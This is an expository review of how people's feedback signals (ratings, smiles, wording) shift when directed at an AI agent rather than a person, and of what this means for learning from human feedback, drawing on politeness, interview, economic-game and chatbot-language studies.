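# How people's feedback changes when it goes to an AI agent instead of a person

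## Feedback signals and three questions about their audience

Household robots, chatbots and other machines that interact with people can learn from how people respond to them. A rating, a correction, a laugh or a sigh carries some information about whether the machine did well, and engineers have built systems that learn from such signals. But people adjust their responses to whoever receives them. They may respond differently to a machine than to a person, and their responses may change again once they know that the machine learns from what they do.

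Suppose a woman watches a robot arm drop a cup while carrying it across a kitchen. The arm's operator is standing next to it. She winces, then smiles a little, perhaps so that he won't feel bad. A week later, she watches the same arm drop another cup. This time the operator is gone, and a colleague has told her that the arm now learns from the faces of people nearby. She frowns and holds the frown. She thinks the two drops are equally bad, but a program that scored them by her facial expressions would rate the second as much worse.

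A feedback signal is anything a person does in response to an agent's behaviour that the agent could learn from, such as a wince, a smile or a frown. "Agent" here means any system that acts, whether a robot, a game-playing program or a chatbot. Explicit feedback is a signal meant to evaluate or instruct the agent, such as a star rating, a keypress that awards a reward, or the words "use the other cloth". Implicit feedback is a reaction that is not aimed at the agent but still carries information about how well it is doing. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with a cleaning robot. Its owner might score it from 1 to 5 in an app. She might also grimace while it works, or redo the job afterwards without meaning to teach it anything. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui,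 Zhang and colleagues, 2020) named the problem of learning a task from such reactions "learning from implicit human feedback".

Chatbot use also produces both kinds of feedback, in very unequal amounts. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers use mouse movements and gaze instead. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) draws on what users type next in ordinary conversations.

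Researchers disagree about how to distinguish explicit from implicit feedback. Metz and colleagues classify a spoken "I was not satisfied" as implicit, because software has to interpret the words before it can use them. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, count language as explicit and reserve "implicit" for side effects of actions people take for other reasons. Purpose is the better criterion for studying how people treat different audiences, since a person can tailor a signal to a listener only if she means it for one. But purpose can be hard to observe. The woman's frown at the second cup may have been explicit feedback, because once she knew that the arm learned from faces, she could have frowned as a signal to it, and the video might not show that she did.

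### From a signal to an update

*UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for tailoring a chatbot to one user from that user's past conversations, notes that satisfaction exists in the user's judgment and that no algorithm can observe it directly. The user's next message is only indirect evidence of satisfaction, and some messages are hardly evidence at all, since they may just move the task along.

So the system has to work backwards from the frown. In the kitchen, it must first determine whether the frown was about the cup or, say, a text message that arrived at the same moment. Then it must turn the frown into a number that predicts how good or bad the woman thought the event was, a step Metz and colleagues call a translation. It uses that number to revise its estimate of what she values, then shifts its behaviour toward actions that score highly under the revised estimate. Translating an explicit signal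 is usually trivial, since a 4 in the app goes in as a 4. Translating a frown requires a statistical model, usually one that engineers have fitted to earlier recordings of faces alongside some independent measure of how the task was going.

Explicit feedback involves guesswork about people, just as implicit feedback does. Recording a user's 4 as a 4 means assuming that people press the number they mean. A system with such a trivial translation step has nowhere to correct for a user who presses 4 out of politeness.

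The best-known use of explicit feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which helped turn raw language models into usable assistants. In its usual form, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Engineers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. At this stage, the reward model replaces the human judges and scores far more answers than they could read.

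### The observation model and its missing term

The guesswork has a standard mathematical form. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of feedback as a choice that the person made from a set of options. Switching a robot off is a choice between pressing the button and leaving it alone, so a press is evidence that the person preferred a motionless robot to whatever it was about to do. The person chooses well but not perfectly, and the probability that she picks option *c* is

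P(*c* | *r*, *C*) = exp(β · *r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β · *r*(*c′*)),

where *r*(*c*) is the value to her of the robot behaviour that option *c* stands for, *C* is the set of options, the sum runs over every option *c′* in *C*, and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. At β = 0 she picks at random. If *C* contains just two chatbot answers and β is 1, the formula gives the rule that most RLHF reward models use: equal scores mean a 50% chance for either answer, and a lead of two points means about 88% for the leader. To learn from a choice, the system applies Bayes' rule. It takes its prior estimate of *r*, multiplies it by the probability of the observed choice under each candidate *r*, and rescales.

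A formula of this sort is an observation model, the learner's assumption about how likely each signal is given the person's true evaluation. In short, it is P(signal | evaluation). The woman in the kitchen calls for something longer:

P(signal | evaluation, what the person believes about the audience).

The effect of the extra term can be illustrated with made-up numbers. Suppose she regards half of all dropped cups as trivial and half as serious. When she thinks nothing is learning from her face, she frowns hard at 20% of the trivial drops and 80% of the serious ones, so the probability that a hard frown means a serious drop is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. Once she knows that her face trains the arm, she frowns hard at 60% of the trivial drops and 90% of the serious ones, so the probability falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. A system that still uses the old rates will continue to estimate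 it at 80%.

Most systems leave this term out. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, reviewed the common approaches and found that they mostly treat people as noisy but unbiased, and as unchanging during an interaction. Metz and colleagues likewise conclude that current RLHF often fails to model context. Their own framework includes a "feedback state" that covers the person's knowledge and fatigue, the interface and the agent. Adjusting β cannot capture the effect, because a lower β treats a person as more erratic in every direction, whereas someone who frowns harder for the camera errs in only one. The option set *C* can represent more of it, because a person who thinks a machine only understands short commands is in effect choosing from a shorter list. But Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes the option set when it is implicit, and that a wrong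 guess about it can spoil the inference.

The omission is defensible, partly because simple models of people keep the learning problem tractable, as Lindner and El-Assady acknowledge. A translation model fitted to real recordings also reflects what the people in them believed, so it will work well enough as long as later users share those beliefs.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a person who shows a robot how to walk to a goal. The robot knows that pavement is allowed but not whether grass is. If grass is allowed, a literal person, who is simply walking, uses grass and pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person, who is walking in order to teach, always takes the grass. Neither crosses grass if it is forbidden. If the robot starts from even odds and sees the person take the pavement, it should put the chance that grass is allowed at one third if the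 person is literal and at zero if she is pedagogic. A robot that mistakes a literal person for a pedagogic one will therefore be too sure that grass is forbidden, and a robot that makes the opposite mistake will not be sure enough.

Milli and Dragan prove that expecting a teacher when the person is literal does at least as much harm as taking a teacher literally, provided that person and robot want the same outcome. The proof compares both mistakes with the case where a literal robot watches a literal person. Replacing that person with a teacher can only help, because by assumption teaching improves on what she did before. The literal robot was already the best possible match for a literal person, so replacing it with one that expects a teacher can only hurt. This is a good reason to be careful about adding a belief term on a hunch, but it doesn't show that the term is unnecessary. The proof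 also doesn't cover people who want the machine to learn something other than their honest opinion.

### Who is watching, does it learn, and from what?

"What the person believes about the audience" covers several beliefs. Between the first cup and the second, the human partner disappeared, the arm became a learner, and the woman found out that it was learning from her face. If her frown grew, any of these three changes could be the cause. Research on the subject also fails to separate them, so it helps to consider each in its own comparison.

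Comparison (a) is between a human partner and a machine partner. In *The Human-or-Machine Matter*, Harel and Marron (2023) argue that "am I interacting with a human or with a machine?" will become a practical question in everyday life, and they note that it does not always have a clear answer. For example, a human agent may be reading out text that a program composed, or a remote supervisor may occasionally take over a self-driving car. Someone's reaction depends on which answer she believes, so researchers can study (a) by changing only the label on an otherwise identical partner.

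Comparison (b) is between a machine that learns and one that does not. Frowning at a machine is just venting unless the machine can learn from it and improve. This comparison is hard to study because a machine that really learns also changes its behaviour, and people react to the behaviour as well as to the learning. A clean test would hold the behaviour fixed and vary only what people are told about whether the machine learns.

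Comparison (c) is between people who know that a particular channel trains the machine and people who do not. Someone may know that a chatbot improves from user feedback but assume that this means the thumbs buttons, when the developer is also using her follow-up messages. She then has reason to rate responses carefully but no particular reason to take the same care with her messages. Observation is a confound here because telling people that a camera feeds their expressions to a learning system also tells them that they are on camera, which alone might change their expressions.

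The table pairs each comparison with an invented result and the questions that the result would leave open.

| Comparison | Invented result | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Person or machine as partner | People criticise a report more bluntly when they think a program wrote it | Would they be blunter still with a program that learns from criticism? |
| (b) Learning or fixed machine | People scold a robot more often when they hear that it learns | Would they scold a human trainee just as often? Do their faces change along with their words? |
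| (c) Channel known or unknown | People frown harder when they know that their frowns train the robot | Would they frown just as hard at a person who asked for honest reactions? |

The comparisons are not fully independent either. Anyone who believes that her face trains a machine must also believe that the machine learns, so any effect of (c) presupposes one answer to (b). People also make assumptions about learning based on whether their partner is a person or a machine. Harel and Marron expect people to report a machine's bad behaviour more readily than a person's, because people see the report as welcome feedback and expect more to come of it. If they are right, a study that changes only the label from "person" to "machine" will also change how much good participants think their feedback does. Human operators learn from faces too, so a human partner is not a neutral baseline.

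### Exaggeration, simplification and strategic feedback

Beliefs about the audience can change a signal in several ways, and the damage to the learner differs from one to the next.

Exaggeration means showing a reaction more strongly than the person's evaluation would otherwise produce. For example, a man who mildly likes a song beams at the tablet that uses its camera to pick his playlist. His smile still correctly indicates that he likes the song, and a system with a measure of how much he exaggerates could scale his smiles back down. If he exaggerates everything to the same degree, the system will rank his songs correctly even without that measure. Errors occur when he exaggerates for some songs and not for others, or when the system compares his smiles with those of someone who doesn't know about the camera.

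Simplification means using a reduced form of a signal, such as shorter, blunter or less varied wording. For example, a manager tells a colleague that her draft is good but the middle drags, and asks if she could perhaps trim the second page, but he types only "shorter" to a chatbot that has produced the same draft. Rescaling the signal can't undo this, because different evaluations can produce the same signal. The manager might have typed "shorter" whether he almost liked the draft or thought it was hopeless.

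In strategic feedback, or gaming, a person chooses a signal to influence what the system learns rather than to report her evaluation. For example, a woman who enjoyed a sentimental film might press thumbs-down because she doesn't want a month of similar recommendations. The signal can therefore be the opposite of the evaluation. It also depends on how she thinks the recommender works, so two people who enjoyed the film equally may press different buttons.

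These categories can overlap. The man with the tablet may be beaming because he wants more songs like this one, which would make his exaggeration strategic as well. Teaching is harder to classify. Milli and Dragan's walker crosses the grass to influence what the robot learns, which resembles gaming, but what she wants it to learn is true. An observer who sees only her path cannot always distinguish her from someone who wants the robot to learn something false.

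## Politeness, smiles and candour toward a partner believed to be a machine

People tend to soften a judgment when the person they are judging asks for it. Reeves and Nass (1996) give the example of a phone call about their own book. If one of them calls, a reader will probably be polite and say that the book was fine, but the reader may be less positive if someone else calls. Reeves and Nass claimed that people show computers the same politeness. If they are right, replacing a human partner with a machine, which is comparison (a), might change people's feedback very little.

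### Are people polite to computers?

In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) had 30 people do a task with a text-based computer and then rate how well it had performed. Some gave their ratings on the same computer, some on an identical one and some on paper. Those who used the same computer gave higher ratings, and their ratings varied less from person to person. A second experiment with another 30 people found the same pattern with computers that used a voice.

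In Heyselaar's (2023) *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, a computer shows each participant 20 facts about American culture and then gives a 12-question test. It tells everyone that the same eight answers were right and praises its own teaching. The computer does very little to seem human, and refers to itself as "this computer", never as "I". At the end, participants rate on a 9-point scale how well words such as "helpful", "fair" and "warm" describe the session.

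These results led to the theory that "computers are social actors" (CASA). According to Heyselaar, Reeves and Nass explained the politeness by evolution. They argued that for nearly all of human history, only living creatures gave social cues such as praise, so people respond to those cues automatically, even when they know a machine is producing them. If so, neither experience with computers nor a few decades of new technology should change the response.

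Heyselaar tested that prediction by repeating the experiment with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands. In the original, which she dates to 1994, the ten people who rated the computer on that same computer gave it an average of 5.6, and the ten who rated it on another computer gave it 4.5. In her replication, both groups gave an average of 5.7. The original researchers had also taken the narrower spread of the same-computer ratings as a sign of white lies, but she found no such difference in spread.

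The original result implies a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations. That is implausibly large for a small courtesy, and a study with groups of ten can easily overestimate an effect. Heyselaar's groups were big enough to rule out a gap close to that size, although she could have missed a real difference of up to about a third of a standard deviation.

She suspects that people were once polite to desktop computers because the machines were new. Even daily users in the early 1990s mostly wrote documents and email, and had never seen a computer praise anyone. She points out that other researchers found that people responded socially to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot in 2016. But she also counts a text chatbot from 2003 as no longer novel, so her explanation needs a measure of novelty that doesn't depend on the experiment's result.

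Heyselaar also suggests that her participants may have been polite on both machines because people now tend to assume that computers share everything through the cloud. Her figures fit this explanation, since both groups' score of 5.7 is close to the polite group's 5.6 in the original study and well above the franker group's 4.5. But this is weak evidence, because it compares raw scores from students in two countries almost thirty years apart. She left out the condition in which participants answered on paper, which might have helped to settle the question.

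Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff, in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, also reported a lack of politeness toward computers, and suggested that politeness might depend on how well the computer performs. Chiasson (2004) found little sign of such effects in children, who responded positively whether or not the software used social cues.

These politeness experiments compared two ways of rating a machine and gave no participant a human partner, so even a solid result would bear on comparison (a) only by analogy. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, noted that many studies in this field lacked a human control group, and that those with one mostly found much weaker social behaviour toward computers than toward people.

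### The same partner under two labels

Aharoni and Fridlund gave forty psychology students a mock job interview over an audio link. All the students answered the same ten recorded questions, in a man's voice that the researchers had filtered so that it could pass for a person or a program. The researchers changed only what they told the students about the interviewer. Half heard that it was a person in a nearby lab, and half that it was an artificially intelligent program. A hidden camera filmed the students, and two judges who didn't know what each student had been told scored the videos.

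Students smiled during 13% of the questions when they were told that the interviewer was human and 8% when they were told it was a computer. Those who believed the interviewer was human were also more likely to start talking again after finishing an answer, to fill the silence. Yet they did not rate the supposed human as more likeable, competent or intelligent, or report feeling happier after talking to him. The ratings are weaker evidence than the smiles, because a sample of 40 could easily miss a modest difference.

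The students knew about the microphone but not the camera. They smiled more for a man even though, as far as they knew, he could not see them. Aharoni and Fridlund compare this to the faces people make on the telephone. It suggests that much of the courtesy is a habit, which people direct at whomever they think they are talking to.

The experiment can't show whether people hold back negative expressions in front of a person, because the researchers had to drop their scores for frowns and looks of disgust, which were too skewed to analyse. The "human" label was also much less convincing than the "computer" label, with belief averaging 0.35 and 0.90 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. Aharoni and Fridlund argue that doubt should have weakened the effect, which makes the difference in smiling more impressive. But some of the extra smiles may have been amusement at an unconvincing story.

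Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, made the same comparison in text, with a more convincing story. Their 130 students imagined that a plane crash had stranded them in a desert, and ranked twelve salvaged items by usefulness for survival. Each student then discussed the list, one item at a time, with a partner described as either "a computer program" or another student next door. A script produced the replies in both cases. The researchers had excluded another ten people who doubted that their partner was human and two who doubted that it was a computer.

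Students wrote more to the "human" and spent longer on each comment. They also made over four times as many relational remarks, such as compliments, agreement, advice, questions and insults. They rated both partners equally expert. The fourfold difference may be somewhat inflated, because the coders built their categories from whatever had helped them guess which transcripts involved a "human". But they guessed without knowing the answer and were right 79% of the time, so the label clearly changed how students wrote.

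*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) used an animated interviewer that asked about sleep and other health topics, nodded, and offered sympathy. The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran it, and others that it worked like a puppet, with a colleague in another room watching, listening and choosing what it said. Regardless of what participants were told, a human operator controlled the interviewer in some sessions and software controlled it in the rest.

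People who believed the interviewer was automated reported less fear that it would judge them. They also scored lower on a questionnaire about impression management, which means adjusting what one shows so that others see one favourably. Whether a person or a machine actually controlled the interviewer had no detectable effect on either measure. The effects of the belief were modest. The paper gives the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its own means and test statistic imply about half that.

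Describing the partner as human also meant that a stranger was watching, so the experiment changed more than the partner's identity. One participant complained about the people listening in the next room and would have said "a lot more stuff" without them. The groups were also no longer fully random after exclusions. The researchers analysed 154 of the 239 people they recruited, and those they left out included everyone who gave the wrong answer about who controlled the interviewer.

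The table's last column puts the three experiments on a common scale by dividing each difference by the typical spread between people, using the figures in each paper.

| Experiment | Measure | "Human" | "Machine" | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharoni and Fridlund | Questions with a smile | 13% | 8% | 0.7 |
| Aharoni and Fridlund | Questions with a filled silence | 47% | 28% | 0.9 |
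| Shechtman and Horowitz | Words per comment | 34.9 | 27.9 | 0.5 |
| Shechtman and Horowitz | Relationship and hostile remarks | 11.9 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Gratch and colleagues | Fear of negative evaluation | 18.6 | 16.5 | 0.4 |
| Gratch and colleagues | Impression management | 59.8 | 56.3 | 0.3 |

### Who an expression is for

The woman in the kitchen winced because the first cup dropped, but she smiled for the operator. If he leaves the room, she has no reason to smile, though she may still wince. The interview results fit this explanation. Aharoni and Fridlund's students directed their smiles at the interviewer, and they smiled less when they thought it was a program. They gave their written ratings to the experimenter in both cases, and those ratings did not detectably change.

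An audience can also make people hide things. Lucas and colleagues later published a fuller report of what appears to be the experiment with the animated interviewer, including an analysis of participants' faces. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, participants let themselves show more intense sadness and spoke more openly about personal matters when they believed they were talking only to a computer. Removing the human audience therefore seems to reduce smiles and increase visible sadness, and both could happen without any change in how people feel.

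The desert conversations suggest that people criticise a machine less frankly than they would a person. Hostile remarks, which included negative feedback such as "You're wrong", were common only when an assertive student faced a pushy partner who was supposedly human. Those students averaged nearly three hostile remarks each, while most other groups averaged fewer than one. Assertive students who got the same pushy messages from a "program" mostly did not respond with hostile remarks.

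The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of honesty. Admitting to poor sleep or family trouble exposes the speaker, so it gets easier when nobody is there to judge. Criticising a partner takes effort and is worth it only if the criticism might change his mind or humble him. The students had no reason to think it would do either to the program. Someone who believes that a machine learns from criticism does have a reason to criticise it, but none of these experiments told participants that the machine would learn.

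If an expression is partly a reaction to an event and partly a signal to an audience, people should still react to events in front of a machine. *Behind the Robot's Smiles and Frowns* (Hofree, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2018) offers some evidence that they do. Twenty-seven students played dice with a lifelike android modelled on Einstein, while electrodes measured activity in the students' smiling and frowning muscles. The android smiled when it won a game and frowned when it lost. It was the student's teammate in some games and opponent in others, so its smile could mean that the student had won or lost.

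The students smiled more when they won and frowned more when they lost, whichever expression the android used to show the result, so they were reacting to what its expression meant for them rather than just copying it. The android's presence may still have mattered, because they frowned more after losing than after winning only when they learned the result from its face, not from a line of text. Hofree and colleagues call that finding preliminary, partly because the text also came from an uninvolved computer rather than from the opponent.

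The experiment had no human opponent, so it shows that people still react to the event in front of a machine, but not whether they react as strongly as they would with a person. There is also evidence that the partner's nature affects facial expressions in ways that have little to do with courtesy. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people who only watched the android did copy its smiles and frowns.

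*Does the Goal Matter?* (Perugia, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues, 2021) compared this kind of mimicry across partners. Forty-five people identified emotions on the faces of a robot, a film of the robot, an animated character and a filmed human. Within the first second, they copied 84% of the human's expressions and 60% of the artificial ones. Over the next four seconds, the figures were 79% and 74%. The filmed human could not see whether anyone smiled back, so a wish to please is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Perugia and colleagues suggest familiarity instead. The human also looked different from the machines, so the study cannot isolate the effect of what people believed about their partner.

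Their results also cast doubt on mimicry as a sign of approval. People liked the physical robot more than the animated character or the filmed robot, but copied it least. The more people copied an artificial face, the less they tended to like it. The researchers think people copied faces when they were struggling to identify the emotion, an explanation that may not apply outside such a task. But a system that counted every returned smile as approval would have ranked these agents in the wrong order.

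### Treating a machine worse when money is at stake

Smiles and kind ratings are free, but economic games show whether people also treat a machine differently when real money depends on it. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five such games online. ChatGPT could decide for one player in each pair, but that player still received the money. Under most conditions, the other player made one choice in case their partner decided and one in case ChatGPT did.

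People were less generous and less cooperative when ChatGPT decided instead of a human. In a game where players can entrust money to a partner, 74% did so with a human and 62% with ChatGPT. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, cooperation fell from 56% to 49%. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. The average offer fell from 4.81 to 4.53. Results in the two remaining games, which reward players for coordinating, moved in the same direction.

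These differences are consistent but mostly small. The fall in offers, for example, is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Asking the same person for both choices may also have enlarged the differences, since it makes people more likely to treat the two cases differently.

People said they cared less about equality when the AI decided. Their concern for the other player's welfare should not have changed, because a person got the money either way. They also expected the AI to be less trustworthy and less cooperative than a person. Their lower trust could therefore be a sensible response to a partner whose behaviour they couldn't predict, while their lower offers look more like unfairness to the person receiving the money.

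These reactions appeared only when people knew that ChatGPT was deciding. In another condition, partners could hand their decision to ChatGPT without disclosing it. Players expected this to happen often, and partners did it 41% of the time. Yet on a combined index of all five games, players behaved much as they did toward a known human. The students in the mock interview also smiled more for the "human", even though many doubted that he was one. In both experiments, people who were unsure behaved as if they had a human partner. If this holds more widely, people who only suspect that they are talking to a machine will give feedback similar to what they would give a person, and may change it as soon as someone tells them.

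The games also give some evidence against Heyselaar's explanation that people treat new technology socially until they get used to it. From the start, players treated ChatGPT worse than they treated people, even though it was only a few years old. The explanation also predicts that people with more experience of ChatGPT would treat it worse, but prior use did not significantly change the size of the gap. The games are only an indirect test, because sharing money is different from being polite in a rating. A direct test would have people rate a chatbot's answers either inside the chat or somewhere they believe the chatbot can't reach.

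### What an audience adds to a rating or a smile

These findings suggest a simple way to add the audience to an observation model. A signal such as a rating can be written as

signal = *e* + *a* + noise,

where *e* is the person's evaluation and *a* is whatever she adds or holds back for the audience. The difference between *a* for a person and *a* for a machine is an offset, which, unlike noise, does not average out.

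Suppose people think an answer deserves 3 out of 5, but add half a point when they believe a person wrote it. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the average will be about 3.5, give or take 0.1 with 100 ratings and 0.01 with 10,000. More ratings make the average more precise but don't correct the half-point error.

A rater who adds half a point to every answer still ranks them correctly. But the ranking can be wrong when a developer combines feedback given to people with feedback given to machines. For example, a company might train a model on customer ratings of its staff and its chatbot. Suppose customers think the chatbot's answer deserves 3.5 and the employee's 3.2, but they add half a point to the employee's rating out of courtesy. The employee's answer then gets 3.7, and the model will learn to prefer it even though customers thought it was worse.

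Systems that read faces would have a similar problem. In the mock interview, all the students heard the same voice ask the same questions, and their ratings of it didn't detectably differ whether they thought it was a person or a computer. A program that measured satisfaction by counting smiles would still have scored the "computer" lower. If it were fitted to people talking with human staff and then installed in a robot, it would tend to underestimate how satisfied the robot's users were. A program that measured sadness would probably overestimate it, because people show more sadness when they think no human is there. Correcting both errors would take a separate adjustment for each signal.

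A constant offset is also the easiest case. White lies are mostly for bad work, so a polite rater might turn a 2 into a 3 but leave a 4 alone. This keeps the answers in the same order but halves the gap between them. If she is polite enough to give everything a 4, her ratings contain no information about quality. The offset can also vary between people. In the desert conversations, assertive students were more hostile toward a partner who pushed them around when that partner was presented as human, but this had little such effect on other students.

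All of this assumes that the label does not change the evaluation itself, which is hard to check. Someone may think less of a poem once she learns that a program wrote it, and her lower rating then accurately reflects her opinion. The equal ratings of the interviewers and of the desert partners suggest that the label left people's evaluations roughly unchanged in those experiments. In the economic games the label did change them, because players expected worse behaviour from ChatGPT. Adding half a point to their ratings of ChatGPT to make up for missing courtesy would have misrepresented their opinion.

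## Shorter and blunter language toward machines

Courtesy affects wording as well as smiles and ratings. A customer planning a trip might greet a human agent, explain that she wants to visit Paris next month, and ask if he could help her find a flight and a hotel. To a chatbot, she might just type "paris next month. flights hotels?", an example from Zhang and Yu's *Mind the Gap* (2025). The two Amazon researchers wanted to know whether real customers make this switch, and whether it makes their messages harder for software to understand.

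### Customers writing to staff and to chatbots

Zhang and Yu compared customers' messages to human agents with customers' messages to chatbots built on large language models. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. Scores for informativeness, clarity and emotional intensity differed by less than 1%, and these differences were not statistically significant.

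So customers dropped courtesies and careful grammar for the chatbot but apparently kept the content. Zhang and Yu found no sign that customers wrote to it with more urgency or anger, as they might have if they believed a chatbot needs stronger signals than a person does. This is evidence against the idea that people generally exaggerate for machines.

But Zhang and Yu concentrated on the start of the conversation, where customers explain what they need. Any frustration at that point is probably about something like a late parcel or a wrong bill. The agent has not yet done anything to praise or criticise, so these messages are not feedback on its behaviour, and customers might show more emotion once it makes a mistake. Harel and Marron mention research suggesting that people are briefer and less polite with chatbots and more likely to end a conversation abruptly. They also cite Hill and colleagues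 (2015) as finding that people may even swear at chatbots.

Harel and Marron suggest that people may be rude in this way because they think a machine can't take offence, or because they don't expect their rudeness to have consequences. Hearing that a chatbot learns from their messages might lead people to choose their words more carefully if they had expected no consequences, but it gives them no reason to change if they are rude because they think the chatbot has no feelings.

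The comparison also doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the difference, because Zhang and Yu do not report assigning customers to people or chatbots at random. Customers with simple requests, which take less explaining, may have preferred the chatbot. The desert experiment is more convincing on this point because it varied only what students believed about their partner, and they wrote shorter comments to the supposed program. Zhang and Yu also describe a 2024 study by Gnewuch and colleagues of a customer service that combined software with human staff. Customers wrote longer and more complex messages when the service disclosed the human involvement, mainly to manage the impression they made.

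The size of the politeness gap is hard to judge. Zhang and Yu could not release their data for privacy reasons and published percentage differences without averages or spreads. Their instructions to Claude also treated politeness and formality as one quality, so a friendly message full of slang could have lost points for being informal. They also describe the messages to chatbots as shorter but give no figures for length.

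### Training on polite messages and testing on blunt ones

A company that launches a chatbot can often train it on years of conversations between customers and human staff. If customers write differently to the chatbot, its training data will differ from the messages it receives, a problem called distribution shift. Zhang and Yu measured how much this hurt performance on one task, picking a customer's purpose from a fixed list based on her first message. They trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on 13,000 messages to human agents and tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots.

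Zhang and Yu then tried to prepare the model for blunter customers. They asked Claude to rewrite the training messages in a terse style and in a formal style, keeping the meaning the same. The terse versions were meant to score one point lower on each of grammar, politeness and vocabulary, and the formal versions one point higher. Zhang and Yu trained one model on the terse versions, one on the formal versions and one on both plus the originals.

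The table shows each set's scores relative to the original messages to human agents, and the accuracy of the model trained on that set relative to the model trained on the originals. The first row restates the gap between real customers' messages in the same relative terms.

| Messages | Grammar | Politeness | Vocabulary | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real messages to chatbots | −5% | −13% | −1% | not tried |
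| Terse rewrites | −16% | −19% | −13% | −2.6% |
| Formal rewrites | +57% | +68% | +48% | −1.8% |
| All three versions pooled | +35% | +45% | +31% | +2.9% |

Training on terse messages made the model worse at understanding terse customers. Zhang and Yu think the range of styles was too narrow, but the table suggests another explanation: Claude exaggerated the terseness in its rewrites. They lost about three times as much grammar as real customers' messages did, and about nine times as much variety of vocabulary. A model trained on such exaggerated messages might do badly even if training on real messages to chatbots would help.

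The gain from the pooled set is also hard to interpret. Zhang and Yu describe the set as the union of the three versions, which would make it up to three times as large as the others, and they report no comparison with a set of equal size. The model may have improved because it saw more examples of each request, whatever their style. The pooled set also scores 35% above the originals for grammar, while an equal mix of the three versions should score about 14% above them. The published scores would fit a set in which about two-thirds of the messages were formal rewrites.

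The gain is small. Zhang and Yu do not give the original model's accuracy, but if it was 80%, a 2.9% relative improvement would raise it to about 82%, or about 31 more correct answers on the test. This gain is the only change from retraining that they mark as statistically significant.

Zhang and Yu also tried changing the messages instead of the model. Whenever a customer's message to a chatbot scored 2 or less on any of the three qualities, Claude rewrote it to sound like a message to a human agent before it reached the model. Accuracy fell by 1.9%. They suspect that the rewriting obscured details the model needed. The same could happen to feedback. If a user types "shorter" and a program expands it into a polite paragraph, the program has to guess how much she liked the draft.

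### Matching a chatbot's words

People also adjust their language to whoever they are talking to, for example by picking up the other person's words. Linguists call this accommodation. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) found that people accommodate chatbots mostly as they do other people, even though they write to chatbots so differently.

Blevins used WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to share, and sampled up to 5,000 in each of eight languages. For a given type of word, she calculated

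convergence = P(reply contains it | previous message contained it) − P(reply contains it).

For example, English-speaking users scored 0.081 for negations such as "not", meaning they were 8.1 percentage points more likely than usual to use a negation just after ChatGPT used one.

ChatGPT's users converged by an average of 3.5 points on common function words such as pronouns, articles and prepositions. People talking to other people averaged between 2.0 and 3.6 points in two English collections, one of everyday dialogues and one of technical support chats. On frequent nouns, ChatGPT's users averaged 14.1 points and people talking to each other averaged 10.3 to 13.2. ChatGPT converged far more than either group, by 6.8 points on function words and 44.2 on nouns.

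These results don't contradict Zhang and Yu's, because Blevins's measure subtracts each writer's usual rate. Suppose a customer says "please" in 60% of her messages to human agents, and in 70% of those that follow a "please" from the agent. With a chatbot, the figures are 20% and 30%. Her convergence is 10 points in both cases, although she says "please" to the chatbot only a third as often. A general drop in politeness would therefore leave the measure unchanged.

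Zhang and Yu looked mainly at how people begin a conversation, whereas Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, followed what happens afterwards. They compared the function words in each user message with those in the chatbot's previous message, using 1,319 long English conversations between WildChat users and GPT-4o. As a baseline, they compared the same user message with a chatbot message from a different conversation. Users' function words were more similar to those of their own chatbot than to those in the baseline message, and the gap widened slightly over the first ten exchanges, mostly because users changed how often they used "I" and "you".

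So a user could start out blunter than she would be with a person and still drift toward the chatbot's style. But the drift is weak, with similarity rising in only about half of the individual conversations. Users said "I" less as they went on, which brought them closer to GPT-4o, but strangers talking on the telephone also said it less over time. That part of the drift may just be how conversations develop.

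Accommodation can still mislead a system that learns from wording, such as one that treats "no" and "not" as signs of dissatisfaction. ChatGPT's users matched its negations much more closely than people in the two human collections matched each other's, where the effect was close to zero. Some of the users' negations may therefore reflect what ChatGPT had just written, or a topic that leads both sides to use negations, and have little to do with the quality of its answer.

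### Speaking to a machine that might not understand

Zhang and Yu suggest that customers write bluntly to chatbots partly because they doubt that chatbots can handle nuance. Chen and colleagues describe research from before today's chatbots in which people copied a computer's sentence structures more than a human partner's, apparently because they thought the computer could process less. Similarly, someone who doubts that a machine will understand "sofa" has good reason to say "couch" if the machine has just used that word.

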